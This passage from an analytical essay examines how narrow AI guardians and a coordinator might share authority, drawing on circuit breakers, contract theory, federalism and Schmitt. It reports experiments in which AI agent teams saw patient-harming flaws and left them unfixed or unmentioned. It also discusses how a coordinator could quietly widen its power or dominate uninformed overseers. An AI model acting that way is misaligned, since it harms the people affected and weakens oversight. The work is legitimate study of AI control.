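With these figures, manual pumping is the best choice whenever the chance of an intruder is between about 8% and 79%, so nobody needs an accurate diagnosis within that range. A good holding action can therefore replace a lot of triage, but someone had to know enough about both farming and computer networks to think of this one.

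Bidding would help with the investigation. The cyberattack guardian could examine the controllers while the guardian against unauthorised training looked for an AI behind them. The disease guardian might recognise the fungus as an infection, but its mandate would prevent it from treating wheat. If designers had given the four guardians a shared responsibility for food, the disease guardian could at least have helped with the diagnosis.

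### Slow harm, false alarms and conflicting responses

These methods work much less well against other threats. A circuit breaker measures each fall from the previous day's close, so a market that fell 6% a day for five days would lose about 27% of its value without triggering a halt. Designers could add a threshold for weekly losses, but harm can also stay hidden. HIV spread for decades before doctors described AIDS in 1981, because infected people usually stay well for years. By the time the number of deaths was unusual enough to detect, the virus had reached several continents. An attacker who controls the sensors could also hide harm deliberately.

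Responding to effects also requires a holding action that is reasonably safe. A pause in trading mostly just delays trades. A reactor that has been shut down still needs cooling to be safe, because its fuel continues to produce heat. If radar seems to show approaching missiles, the nuclear guardian may have no safe option, since a false alarm could start a war and silence during a real attack could lead to more deaths. If it waited for visible effects, it would respond only after the missiles had exploded.

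People can also trigger a response on purpose. Attackers might send false harvest data until governments had emptied their grain reserves, then destroy a real harvest. *Circuit Breakers*, a survey of international trading venues, found that 92% of the exchanges that responded publish their thresholds in full, while three keep some details secret to prevent deliberate triggering. Keeping guardians' thresholds secret would make them harder to manipulate, but would also make it more difficult for the public to hold them to account. Designers could instead require several kinds of evidence, such as sensor data, satellite images and field inspections, though collecting it would take longer.

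Even honest participants may react to a threshold in harmful ways. In 2016 advisers to the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, cited evidence from China that traders hurry to sell as a trading halt approaches, which pushes prices towards the threshold. The Working Group found no sign of this at the 7% or 13% thresholds in March 2020, and had no data for the 20% threshold.

Two sets of rules can also work against each other. In March 2020, the main S&P 500 futures contract could fall only 5% overnight, while the stock market could fall 7% before trading halted. The contract reached its limit before three of the four halts, so it could not show how much further traders expected prices to fall. The futures exchange was also not connected to the data feed that announced the halts, so its staff learned of them on a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute later, after some 4,400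 more contracts had traded. A similar delay in responding to an intruder in an irrigation network could allow a great deal of damage.

Guardians could avoid some conflicts by reserving a system before changing it, which would give the others a chance to object. If the cyberattack guardian was about to disconnect an intruder that another guardian was still tracing, a fixed order of priority could determine which action came first, as the order of safety functions does in a reactor. But a fixed order will sometimes be wrong. If disconnecting always came first, the AI behind the attacks might escape every time.

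A threat that nobody claims could still set off a response to its effects, so the two methods work better together than alone. Neither would help with a threat that no guardian claimed and that crossed no threshold until it was too late. Even if someone noticed such a threat, these rules would not determine who had the right to act on it.

### The people behind the thresholds

Simple rules often contain a lot of expert knowledge. The committee behind the boiling-water reactor procedures includes specialists in plant operation, engineering, severe accidents and emergency response. Operators need much less of this knowledge in an emergency because the committee has already built it into the procedures they follow.

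The history of the circuit breakers shows how much judgment it can take to set a few numbers. In 1988, the year after a crash, the exchanges chose thresholds of 12% and 19% falls. They expressed these as points on the Dow Jones index, and by 1997 the point values, though they had been changed, amounted to falls of only about 5% and 8%. The first halt came that October after a fall of 4.5%. The market had fallen at least that far on 11 days since 1945. A second halt that afternoon closed the market early, and the prospect of an early close may have encouraged people to sell after the first halt. The exchanges then raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes, without reaching the lowest threshold. Two years later the exchanges adopted the present figures.

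People, not a program, noticed that the thresholds were wrong, and they did so by thinking about why markets fall and what a halt is for. After the halts of March 2020, an industry task force with about 45 people at each meeting recommended changes that brought the futures limits into line with those for stocks. A 2022 New York Stock Exchange proposal, published by the SEC, would have the exchanges analyse every future market-wide halt and recommend improvements.

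People also use judgment when applying the rules. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 76% of the offices that had ever notified WHO of a possible emergency said they relied mostly or completely on Annex 2. The rest relied on it less or not at all, or were unsure. People's judgment is not always good, and one respondent suggested that "fear of its impact" might explain a decision not to notify. In *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) found that about a quarter of 133 offices worried that early communication with WHO might needlessly alarm their own governments.

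Training a coordinator to imitate this judgment would be hard because officials often leave no record of their reasons. Talwar and Kirk (2026), in *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, examined 951 events reported to Australia's office. They could not determine why the office had told other countries about some events but not others, or which events it had reported to WHO.

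So these methods do depend on general understanding, as the breadth premise would predict. But that understanding is spread among many people, most of whom have no power to give orders during a crisis, and much of it goes into the rules years in advance. The argument for a ruler holds only if one system must have broad understanding at the moment of decision. That seems unnecessary where harm is visible early and there is a safe way to hold it back.

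It's harder to say the same about threats that develop faster than people can revise the rules. The exchanges could learn from their mistakes in 1997 and 2010 because the market survived both, but the guardians' first failure might leave no chance to learn from it. Their designers could get some experience from drills, as the exchanges do from industry-wide tests four times a year, but drills mostly test responses to failures someone has already imagined.

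## Who may act when no mandate fits

Even a coordinator that correctly identified the wheat fungus would have no guardian to assign it to. Someone still has to be allowed to treat the wheat, and according to the residual authority premise, that must be whoever decides which guardian handles a threat. Economists and lawyers have long studied the same problem in contracts.

### Why mandates have gaps

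Suppose a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, and the book sells better than expected. The contract does not mention a second print run. In this example from *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986), whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print more. Grossman and Hart distinguish specific rights, which a contract sets out, from residual rights of control, which cover every other use of an asset. They define owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it.

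A contract with no gaps would have to state what to do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour during training, and argues that both are incomplete for similar reasons. People cannot think of everything, and some of what they do think of isn't worth writing down. They cannot clearly describe or verify some conditions. They also leave some gaps on purpose, expecting to know more later.

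The same reasons apply to mandates. The designers of the disease guardian may never have thought of wheat, or may have decided that plant disease was not worth another guardian. A mandate covering "attacks directed by an AI" would be clearly worded but hard to apply when nobody can tell who directed the attack. A longer list of cases would leave fewer gaps, but it might still not cover an undiscovered fungus.

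People often manage with incomplete contracts because they understand what the contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A person hired to move the boxes would walk around the vase, because courts, employers and custom all treat breaking it as wrong. Lawyers call such unwritten duties implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AIs to be able to consult laws and norms in a similar way.

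A disease guardian with this ability might decide to treat the wheat, since the people who told it to save lives presumably did not want a famine. It might instead decide that they wrote "human disease" to keep it away from farms. Choosing between these readings takes broad understanding, and in choosing, the guardian would be setting the limits of its own power.

When no mandate fits, some parties still have the right to act, because residual rights normally belong to the owners of particular assets. The printer can decide how to use the press but has no say over the publisher's other books. In the crop failure, the irrigation companies may switch off their own networks, farmers may spray their own fields, and governments may release their own grain. They had these rights before anyone built a guardian. Someone has to decide what to do with each pump and each grain store, but no single party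 needs the right to command them all.

Dividing the rights works badly if a response needs many assets at once. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant built beside a coal mine. The contract requires pure coal but cannot list every impurity. Ten years later, the mine's owner may be entitled to supply high-ash coal and can demand a high price for anything cleaner. The plant's owner could prevent this by buying the mine, but the mine's manager would then have less reason to look for improvements, because the new owner might take the gains. Hart concludes that it is sometimes better for one owner to hold all the residual rights and sometimes better to split them. In the crop failure, one irrigation company that refused to disconnect could leave the intruder a way back into all the others.

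Grossman and Hart assume that the parties can renegotiate at no cost once they know what has happened. In an emergency there may be no time to negotiate, which is a good reason to settle beforehand who decides. But Grossman and Hart also give a reason to hesitate before choosing the coordinator. An owner cannot make a binding promise to intervene only in certain cases, because residual rights are the powers that nobody could specify in advance. A coordinator's promise to use its authority over "anything else" sparingly would be just as hard to enforce.

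### Assigning, stretching, commissioning and acting

*Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) draws on this theory to separate responsibility for writing a mandate, carrying it out and handling the cases it leaves unresolved. Handling unresolved threats can involve four different powers, which need not belong to the same holder:

- assigning a threat to a guardian, such as sending new malware to the cyberattack guardian
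- stretching a mandate, such as letting the disease guardian treat wheat
- commissioning a new guardian, such as one for plant diseases, as Drexler's service-builder might do
- acting directly, by spraying the fields or ordering their owners to do so

A coordinator needs no residual authority to assign a threat that a mandate clearly covers. The cyberattack guardian, for example, already has the right to deal with malware, so the coordinator only has to tell it where the malware is. If the mandate is vague, though, deciding that it covers a case can amount to extending the mandate.

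A court can expand a mandate by reinterpreting it, as the US Supreme Court did in 1942. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. Roscoe Filburn, a farmer in Ohio, grew more wheat than federal rules allowed and argued that the extra was for use on the farm. The Court ruled that Congress could limit it because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. The wording of the Constitution stayed the same, but Congress could now regulate wheat that never left the farm where it grew. A coordinator with the final say on what mandates mean could expand them in the same way, even if its designers had given it no power to change them.

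Commissioning a new guardian is too slow to stop an intruder, but its effects last longest because the guardian would still exist after the emergency, with whatever powers its mandate contained. A coordinator that could commission guardians freely might gradually accumulate systems that answered to it. Designers could let it propose new guardians but require people to approve them.

The power to act directly is the easiest to withhold, by giving the coordinator no connection to any pump or sprayer. But an unlimited power to extend mandates would have nearly the same effect as being able to act directly. If the coordinator could authorise the disease guardian to do anything and then assign it the job, it would control the guardian's laboratories.

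The residual authority premise is therefore too strong as it stands. A coordinator that only assigns threats under clear mandates and reports the rest can do its job without any right to act or give orders. Someone would still have to treat the wheat, and an experiment with teams of AI agents suggests what can happen when no one is responsible for a problem.

### Eight coders and a manager

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks where business goals conflicted with ethical ones. The teams did better on the business goals but worse on the ethical ones. Agents concentrated on their own parts of the job and overlooked limits that applied to the whole job. In the consulting tasks, when some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them.

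In a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens and how to prevent it. In their main task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 labelled patient records, and the researchers tested each program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' instructions described a missed case as fatal.

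The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. Even a perfect program could treat only 14 patients within the budget, which was half the number who had sepsis. The agents knew about both goals and had to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

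In the ordinary team, a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. All nine agents ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five Claude models made by Anthropic. They also gave the whole task to a single agent.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the ordinary team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

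Srinivasan and colleagues then tried various changes to the team. In one, all the agents shared a group chat. In another, the manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. The manager could also write a document setting out what safety required of the whole system. This table gives the percentage points that each arrangement added to the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team:

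| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety document | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |

A gain of 84.2 points means the ordinary Mythos team caught at most about 16% of cases on average. The group chat closed most of the gap with Mythos but slightly worsened results with Opus 4.6. Only the combination of lead and document worked reliably with all five models. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system.

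To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers had another AI read the agents' transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix the problem. With Mythos Preview, ordinary teams did each of these less often than single agents did. Some agents noticed the harm but left it to someone else, argued that it needed no fixing, or finished their work without mentioning it.

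Across all five models, the single agent's program caught 24 points more than the ordinary team's. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they statistically account for 84% of the original difference. They account for 76% of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. The document seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own modules without making them check the whole program. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that these percentages are not causal, because they assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed whether agents tested and fixed the program.

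The second task was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles, where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Averaged over the models, the safety lead alone added 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The lead and document together added 8.5, compared with 12.4 for a single agent. The explanation that works for sepsis is much weaker here. The same three behaviours accounted for 16% of the single agent's advantage, which was not statistically significant, and ordinary Mythos teams did almost as well as single agents even though they never noticed the misinformation.

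The researchers also had agents write ten kinds of consulting proposal, some for ethically dubious requests such as evading sanctions. Another AI scored the proposals against the ethical principles in Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. With Opus 4.1, teams scored clearly below a single agent. Adding an ethics lead who had authority over the team but came from outside the normal chain of delegation raised the score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. Gaps were smaller with most other models.

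These results support a modest version of the residual authority premise. A group of specialists may let a serious harm pass because preventing it is nobody's job, and putting one of them in charge of the whole can help. Telling every coder to fix any safety problem in any module did not reliably help, although it gave them all much the same permission as the lead. Requiring coders to report problems to the manager did not reliably help either. The manager could read files but not edit them, and coders who never tested the whole program would have had little to report.

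It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from authority. All the coders shared one workspace and had tools for editing files, so the lead gained a duty to check the whole program and permission to change other agents' work, more than any new ability. The experiment did not include a lead who had the duty without the permission. If the benefit came from checking, a coordinator with no power to give orders might have done just as well.

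The lead was also an ordinary coder running on the same model as the rest of the team. It did not need to be more intelligent or more general than the others, which counts against the idea that whoever holds residual authority must be far more capable than the guardians. But all the agents were general models, whereas a virology specialist made responsible for the whole crop failure might not understand the irrigation system well enough to help.

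The task was also much easier than dealing with a new threat. The instructions stated the safety goal, and any agent could measure the harm by running the program on labelled records. Nobody could rerun the crop failure with a different response or look up how many fields each response would save.

### Giving the coordinator the rest

Whoever holds residual authority may misuse it or use it badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three possible holders of the right to decide on unforeseen uses of personal data. Companies holding the data would exploit it. The people the data describes would tire of repeated requests for consent. An intermediary might pursue its own interests or fall under someone else's influence. Similar failures could affect guardians that set their own limits, officials who had to rule on every odd sensor reading, and a coordinator trusted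 to act for everyone.

If the coordinator had the authority to act, it could respond to the crop failure very quickly. It could have workers pump water by hand while it disconnected the controllers, and order farmers to spray their fields as soon as a laboratory identified the fungus. But if it misjudged the cause, it could shut off the water to every surviving field before anyone objected.

Canada's constitution gives most unassigned powers to the federal government. Under section 91 of the Constitution Act, 1867, the federal parliament may make laws for the "peace, order, and good government" of Canada on matters not assigned to the provinces. The drafters did not foresee aeroplanes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that aviation was a federal matter. But the provinces keep local and private matters, and the courts have interpreted the federal power fairly narrowly. The Supreme Court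 upheld national minimum prices for carbon emissions in 2021, partly because a province that failed to act could harm the others.

A similar test would let the coordinator act on a fungus that could spread from one country's fields to another's, but not on one confined to a single valley. Someone other than the coordinator would have to apply the test, as courts do in Canada, because otherwise the coordinator could decide that everything was a common concern.

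The coordinator's authority could also depend on circumstances. Hart describes venture-capital contracts in which investors take control of a company if its earnings fall below an agreed level, and give up most of their control if the company does very well. Similarly, a coordinator might gain the right to act on an orphan threat only when the expected harvest fell below a set level. Like other thresholds, this one would miss hidden harm, and anyone able to fake the harvest data could trigger the coordinator's powers.

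### Leaving the rest with people

The United States takes the opposite approach from Canada. Under the Tenth Amendment, powers that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states belong to the states or the people. A charter for guardians could have a similar clause, giving the AI systems only the powers on their lists and leaving all others to human governments. As Filburn's case shows, such a clause offers little protection if someone can interpret the lists broadly.

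In the crop failure, the coordinator would report that no guardian was responsible for the wheat disease, and agriculture ministries would decide whether to spray, quarantine farms or plant something else. That might take days or weeks, which a slow-spreading fungus may allow. An intruder leaves far less time, but the cyberattack guardian already handles intruders, so the faster threat in this example requires no residual authority. Until someone finds out whether the cause is a fungus or an intruder, officials could rely on a temporary measure they had approved beforehand, such as pumping by hand.

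Officials would be a poor choice to handle a threat that spreads fast and falls under no one's mandate. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) suggests that AI agents keep control over urgent local decisions and routine ones with limited risk, while people keep control over long-term strategy, novel tasks that involve value judgments, and decisions whose harm may be irreversible. An unfamiliar threat that spreads within minutes falls into both groups because it is urgent and novel. The paper proposes handing uncertain decisions to a person, but leaves open how to do this early enough for the person to understand the information and act.

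The officials might also have authority in name only. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss economists' distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. If ministers knew only what the coordinator told them about the wheat, the coordinator might hold most of the real authority even though the ministers held the formal authority.

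### Requiring the guardians to agree

The guardians could also hold residual authority jointly. The European Union has a rule of this kind in Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Union act without a specific power if this is necessary to reach one of the treaties' objectives. The European Commission must propose the measure, the European Parliament must consent, and the member states' governments must agree unanimously. An earlier version of the article was the legal basis for a 1979 law protecting wild birds, passed when the treaty gave no specific power over the environment.

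In 1996 the European Court of Justice ruled that the earlier version of the article did not let the Community join the European Convention on Human Rights, because joining would have amounted to amending the treaty. Joint agreement can therefore extend a mandate to a new case without letting the parties rewrite the whole arrangement.

Under such a rule, the disease guardian could treat the wheat only if the other three agreed. This would make it hard for any one guardian to expand its role, but it would let a broken or hacked guardian block the treatment. If each of the four independently had a 95% chance of supporting a treatment that was needed, all four would support it only 81% of the time. Requiring just three of the four to agree would raise the chance of approval to 99%, but would make it easier for guardians with a shared fault to approve something harmful.

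Joint decisions can also leave nobody responsible when the group fails to act. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count someone as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, they could have prevented it whatever the others did. Suppose the four guardians vote at the same time and treatment requires all four votes. If the vote fails, none of them is responsible, because none could have guaranteed that it would pass. If it passes and the treatment ruins the harvest, all four are responsible, because each could have blocked it.

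Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone can see what has already happened, a procedure for yes-or-no decisions always leaves someone responsible if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, every possible course of events reaches a point where one participant alone can settle the matter either way. In a companion paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), they show that when participants take turns, ensuring that no two are ever responsible for the same outcome also requires an elected dictatorship. With only two participants, one of them must be able to determine the outcome from the start.

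The "dictator" in this result decides only one question and may be different each time, so the result doesn't prove that guardians need a ruler. Suppose the coordinator has to pass each threat to one guardian, which then decides alone whether to act. Someone is always responsible, but the coordinator can never guarantee either outcome. If the coordinator may also decide the question itself, it becomes a dictator in every case, even those it passes on. Naumov and Tao give the example of a university dean who may either make a decision or leave it to a committee. The dean is responsible for the committee's decision because the dean could have made the opposite one. A coordinator's power to act directly therefore matters far more than its power to assign.

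The theorems concern who can be blamed for a harm, not whether anyone prevents it. A guardian might treat the wheat even if nobody could blame it for not doing so. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the theorems do not predict the sepsis results, which measured how working in a team changes what agents do about a harm.

### Displaced people and the provider of last resort

If nobody held residual authority, the guardians would leave the fungus alone. Farmers and governments could still respond under ordinary law, but no one would have a duty to check that their efforts were enough. Aid agencies had a similar problem for years with people who fled their homes but stayed in their own country.

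*Independent review of the IASC response to internal displacement* (Sida, Mooney and colleagues, 2024) describes how the needs of internally displaced people fell into gaps between the agencies. (The IASC, or Inter-Agency Standing Committee, brings together UN agencies and other aid organisations.) At first the agencies relied on a "collaborative approach", in which all shared responsibility. A 2005 review found that nobody was accountable for essential work such as managing camps and providing emergency shelter. The system depended on goodwill and on the skill of the coordinator in each country.

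The agencies then divided the work into clusters, each covering one kind of need and led by one or two organisations. A cluster's lead agency is also its "provider of last resort". According to the IASC's *Operational Guidance on the Concept of 'Provider of Last Resort'*, endorsed in 2008, the lead agency must first call on its partners to fill any critical gap. If they don't, it may have to fill the gap itself, provided it can reach the area, conditions are safe enough and money is available. If there is no money, it must keep trying to raise some. The Red Cross federation, which helps lead the shelter cluster, never accepted the duty and promised only to do its utmost.

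A provider of last resort mainly has a duty to supply services, not a general right to command other agencies. The duty applies separately within each cluster, so no single agency is responsible for every unfilled gap. Under a narrower definition in a Global Nutrition Cluster document (2015), the gap must also appear in the country's humanitarian response plan, so a problem too new to be in the plan might not qualify.

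Under this system, the organisations that lead the food security cluster would have to try to feed people after the crop failure, whatever had killed the wheat. They would not have to cure the fungus or find the intruder. If hunger forced people to leave home, the cause of the crop failure could affect which organisations helped them. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, takes on shelter and camps when conflict displaces people, while the Red Cross federation and the International Organization for Migration do so after disasters. Sabotaged irrigation might count as conflict and a fungus as a disaster.

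Guardians could have similar duties. The disease guardian might become the last resort for any biological threat, including the wheat fungus, and the cyberattack guardian for any threat involving software. This would leave fewer threats without a guardian and wouldn't give anyone authority over everything, but some threats could still fall outside all of these wider areas or into several of them.

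Sida and colleagues conclude that the aid agencies' clusters improved on what came before, but that the response to displacement is still often late and poorly coordinated. In Mozambique, it took four years to activate the clusters after conflict broke out in the north, while the number of displaced people rose from 100,000 to 646,000. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an emergency appeal came eight months after people began to flee an offensive that displaced 600,000. The reviewers partly blame weak leadership. Country coordinators are responsible for the whole response but have little power over the agencies, which answer to their own headquarters.

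The reviewers want coordinators to have more authority in practice to organise the clusters. *The humanitarian Reset* (Chaiban and Waaijman, 2025) recommended cutting the number of clusters from 11 to 8 and letting each country's coordinator and aid leadership team decide which ones to activate. The Global Protection Cluster has since begun merging its groups for child protection, gender-based violence and mine clearance. Wider clusters should leave fewer gaps, though Chaiban and Waaijman warn that mergers can lose expertise. They also see a risk that stronger coordinators might give cluster staff tasks that the leadership team never agreed to.

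## When a coordinator becomes a sovereign

Aid coordinators are responsible for managing a whole crisis but command almost nobody. Under the sovereignty premise, a coordinator with broad understanding and residual authority would end up ruling. Whether that is true depends on what counts as ruling and who could stop the coordinator.

### Two kinds of sovereign

A coordinator could be a sovereign in Bostrom's sense without being one in the political sense, or the other way round.

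A coordinator that deals with any threat on its own initiative is a sovereign in Bostrom's sense, even if a council of governments can cancel its orders and switch it off, and so keeps final authority. An oracle that only named the guardian for each threat would not be authorised to act, but it would have final authority over every assignment if the guardians had to obey and nobody could appeal.

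These coordinators are dangerous for different reasons. If the coordinator that acts has slightly wrong goals, it could do great harm before the council meets, which is the control problem that narrow guardians were meant to reduce. The one that answers questions might have no goals at all, but whoever could influence its answers would have power over every guardian. Addressing one of these dangers does not necessarily address the other.

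### Who decides on the exception

The German jurist Carl Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) with a definition: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He meant a danger so extreme that someone suspends the whole legal order to deal with it, rather than just issuing an ordinary emergency decree. Schmitt's sovereign decides both whether such a danger exists and what to do about it.

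Schmitt argued that nobody can foresee the details of an extreme emergency, so no law can set out in advance when one exists or which remedies are allowed. A constitution can at most name the person who may act, and if nothing checks that person, that person is the sovereign. Schmitt traced the idea to old disputes over who was responsible for matters that nobody's powers covered. This is very close to the question of who should deal with an orphan threat.

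George Schwab, who translated the book, describes Schmitt's sovereign as asleep in normal times and waking when an exception threatens. A coordinator might likewise pass malware to the cyberattack guardian for years, and nobody would learn who was really in charge until an exception arose, such as the wheat dying.

Schmitt sided with the Nazis after they came to power in 1933, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* recounts that he defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial. This is a reason to look closely at what the argument would permit, though it doesn't refute the argument. Schmitt wanted the president, rather than a court, to be the guardian of the constitution. Vinx argues in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship* that this would not adequately protect individuals and minorities.

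The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several replies to Schmitt. Legal systems have rules about who may decide as well as what to decide, so they can provide for a final decision on each question without giving one person the final decision on all of them. They can also set conditions for declaring an emergency and restrict what officials may do during one. In many democracies today, nobody could successfully suspend all the laws, and it would be odd to conclude that these countries have no legal order.

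The Roman republic is another counterexample. In a crisis, a consul could name a dictator, normally at the Senate's request. The dictator held extraordinary powers for up to six months, but these powers were delegated, and his task was to defend the existing constitution. Schmitt agreed that such a dictator was not a sovereign.

Schmitt also conceded that time limits, mutual control and lists of permitted powers would make the question of sovereignty less significant without eliminating it. That may be enough for people designing guardians, who need to make control difficult to seize and unlikely to last, but don't need to prove that nobody could ever seize it.

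But a legal check can fail in practice when the person it restrains can dismiss the body that enforces it. Under Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution, the president could take emergency measures and parliament could demand an end to them. In July 1930 parliament voted to revoke President Hindenburg's emergency decrees on the budget. Hindenburg dissolved parliament the same day and soon issued new decrees.

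### Competence over competence

German lawyers use the word *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* for the power to decide how far one's own powers extend. Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, considered this power when members of parliament and others challenged the Lisbon Treaty, which reorganised the European Union. In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009*, the court approved the treaty but held that the German constitution forbids giving the EU this power. Any transfer of powers to the EU has to be limited and, in principle, revocable.

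The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that an international organisation will develop policies of its own and tend to read its powers generously. But it saw a danger when those powers are vague and the organisation has the final say on what they mean, without outside scrutiny, because the organisation is then on a path towards setting its own powers. The court therefore reserved the right to review whether the EU had exceeded the powers its member states gave it.

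The EU's Court of Justice also claims the last word on EU law, and the two courts have never settled which is right. In 2020 the German judges ruled that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers by approving a bond-buying programme of the European Central Bank. The bank supplied a fuller justification, the German parliament accepted it, and the purchases continued. This counts against Schmitt, since the EU has worked for decades without anyone establishing who has the final say. But it has worked because both courts usually avoid a confrontation and have time to wait. Two rival authorities dealing with an intruder in the irrigation network would not have months to agree.

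A coordinator that only interprets the guardians' mandates decides the extent of their powers, not its own. If it also holds residual authority, its own mandate is whatever no guardian covers, so it gains power each time it reads a guardian's mandate narrowly. For example, if it ruled that irrigation controllers were farm machinery and not computers, the cyberattack guardian would lose authority over the irrigation network and the coordinator would gain it. The two powers together support the sovereignty premise better than either does alone.

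### A court that only sorts

France once had an arbiter with a similar interest in the result. French administrative courts hear most disputes with the state, and ordinary courts hear other cases. Until 1872, according to the Tribunal administratif de Bastia, an administrative court in Corsica, the Conseil d'État assigned cases when the two court systems disagreed. The Conseil d'État was the highest administrative body, so it could favour its own side. Since then a separate court, the Tribunal des conflits, has assigned these cases. Its judges come in equal numbers from the highest court in each system.

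The Tribunal des conflits handles cases that both sides claim, which resemble boundary-crossing threats, and cases that both decline, which resemble orphans. Its *Rapport 2007* lists 60 new cases that year. Both sides claimed eleven of them, and both had already declined only one. Lower courts had referred another 35. If one side has turned a case away, a court on the other side that also wants to decline it must ask the Tribunal first, so most potential orphans are assigned a court before both sides have declined them.

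The Tribunal cannot try the cases it assigns, with one exception that Parliament created in 1932 after a private car collided with an army vehicle. The ordinary courts had cleared one driver and the administrative courts had cleared the other, which left an injured passenger with no compensation. The exception lets the Tribunal decide such cases itself, and it judged one in 2007.

Even so, sorting can have large effects. In 1873 the Tribunal had to decide which court would hear the case brought by the family of Agnès Blanco, a five-year-old injured by a wagon from a state tobacco factory. It awarded no damages, but it sent the case to the administrative courts and declared that the state's liability followed special rules and not the ordinary Civil Code. In choosing the court, it also chose the law that applied, and much of French administrative law grew out of that decision.

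The judges in the Blanco case were evenly divided, and the justice minister cast the deciding vote. *Compétence de la juridiction administrative* (2021) explains that the minister presided over the Tribunal until a reform in 2015 but in practice took part only to break ties. That happened 11 times in more than 3,000 decisions. Critics still objected strongly to a member of the government deciding which courts had power over the government. The Blanco decision suggests they were right to worry, even though ministers rarely voted.

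The Tribunal has stayed a sorter for reasons that might not hold for a coordinator. Every dispute can go to one side or the other, so none is left for the Tribunal to handle. It also can't act until someone brings it a case, and other institutions carry out the judgments.

A body that assigns cases and has a stake in who gets them can also be fairly harmless if the categories are clear. Under a recent reform, national courts send all their questions about EU law to the Court of Justice, which passes some to the lower General Court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) reports that it has sorted nearly 100 questions and passed on about nine in ten. Those it passed on fell entirely within six listed areas, including value-added tax and passengers' rights. Such a specific list leaves the Court of Justice little room to keep cases for itself. A coordinator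 would have far more room to keep a new threat for itself when the threat fits nothing on its list.

### Authority that follows information

So far the danger has come from powers that someone grants or a referee takes, but a subordinate can also end up deciding without any such power. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, attribute the gap between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control) to differences in information. A superior with formal authority can overrule any proposal, but one who knows little about the options will usually approve what a better-informed subordinate suggests, because picking something else blindly would probably be worse.

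Let E be the probability that the overseers find out for themselves what each response would do, and e the probability that the coordinator does. Suppose the two are independent. The overseers make their own choice whenever they are informed. The coordinator's view prevails when it is informed and they are not, which has probability (1 − E)e. If the coordinator is informed 90% of the time, the results are:

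| Chance that the overseers are informed | Overseers make their own choice | Coordinator's view prevails | Nobody is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The overseers have the same legal rights in every row, but in the bottom row the coordinator settles about nine in ten well-informed decisions. Removing its authority to give orders would not change this, so the sovereignty premise may hold even where the residual authority premise fails.

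The coordinator's view may be right. Suppose there is a 95% chance that informed overseers would choose the response it prefers. In the bottom row, the chance that the overseers approve a response they would have rejected if informed is then only about 4% (0.81 × 0.05). If the chance of agreement were 50%, that figure would be about 40%.

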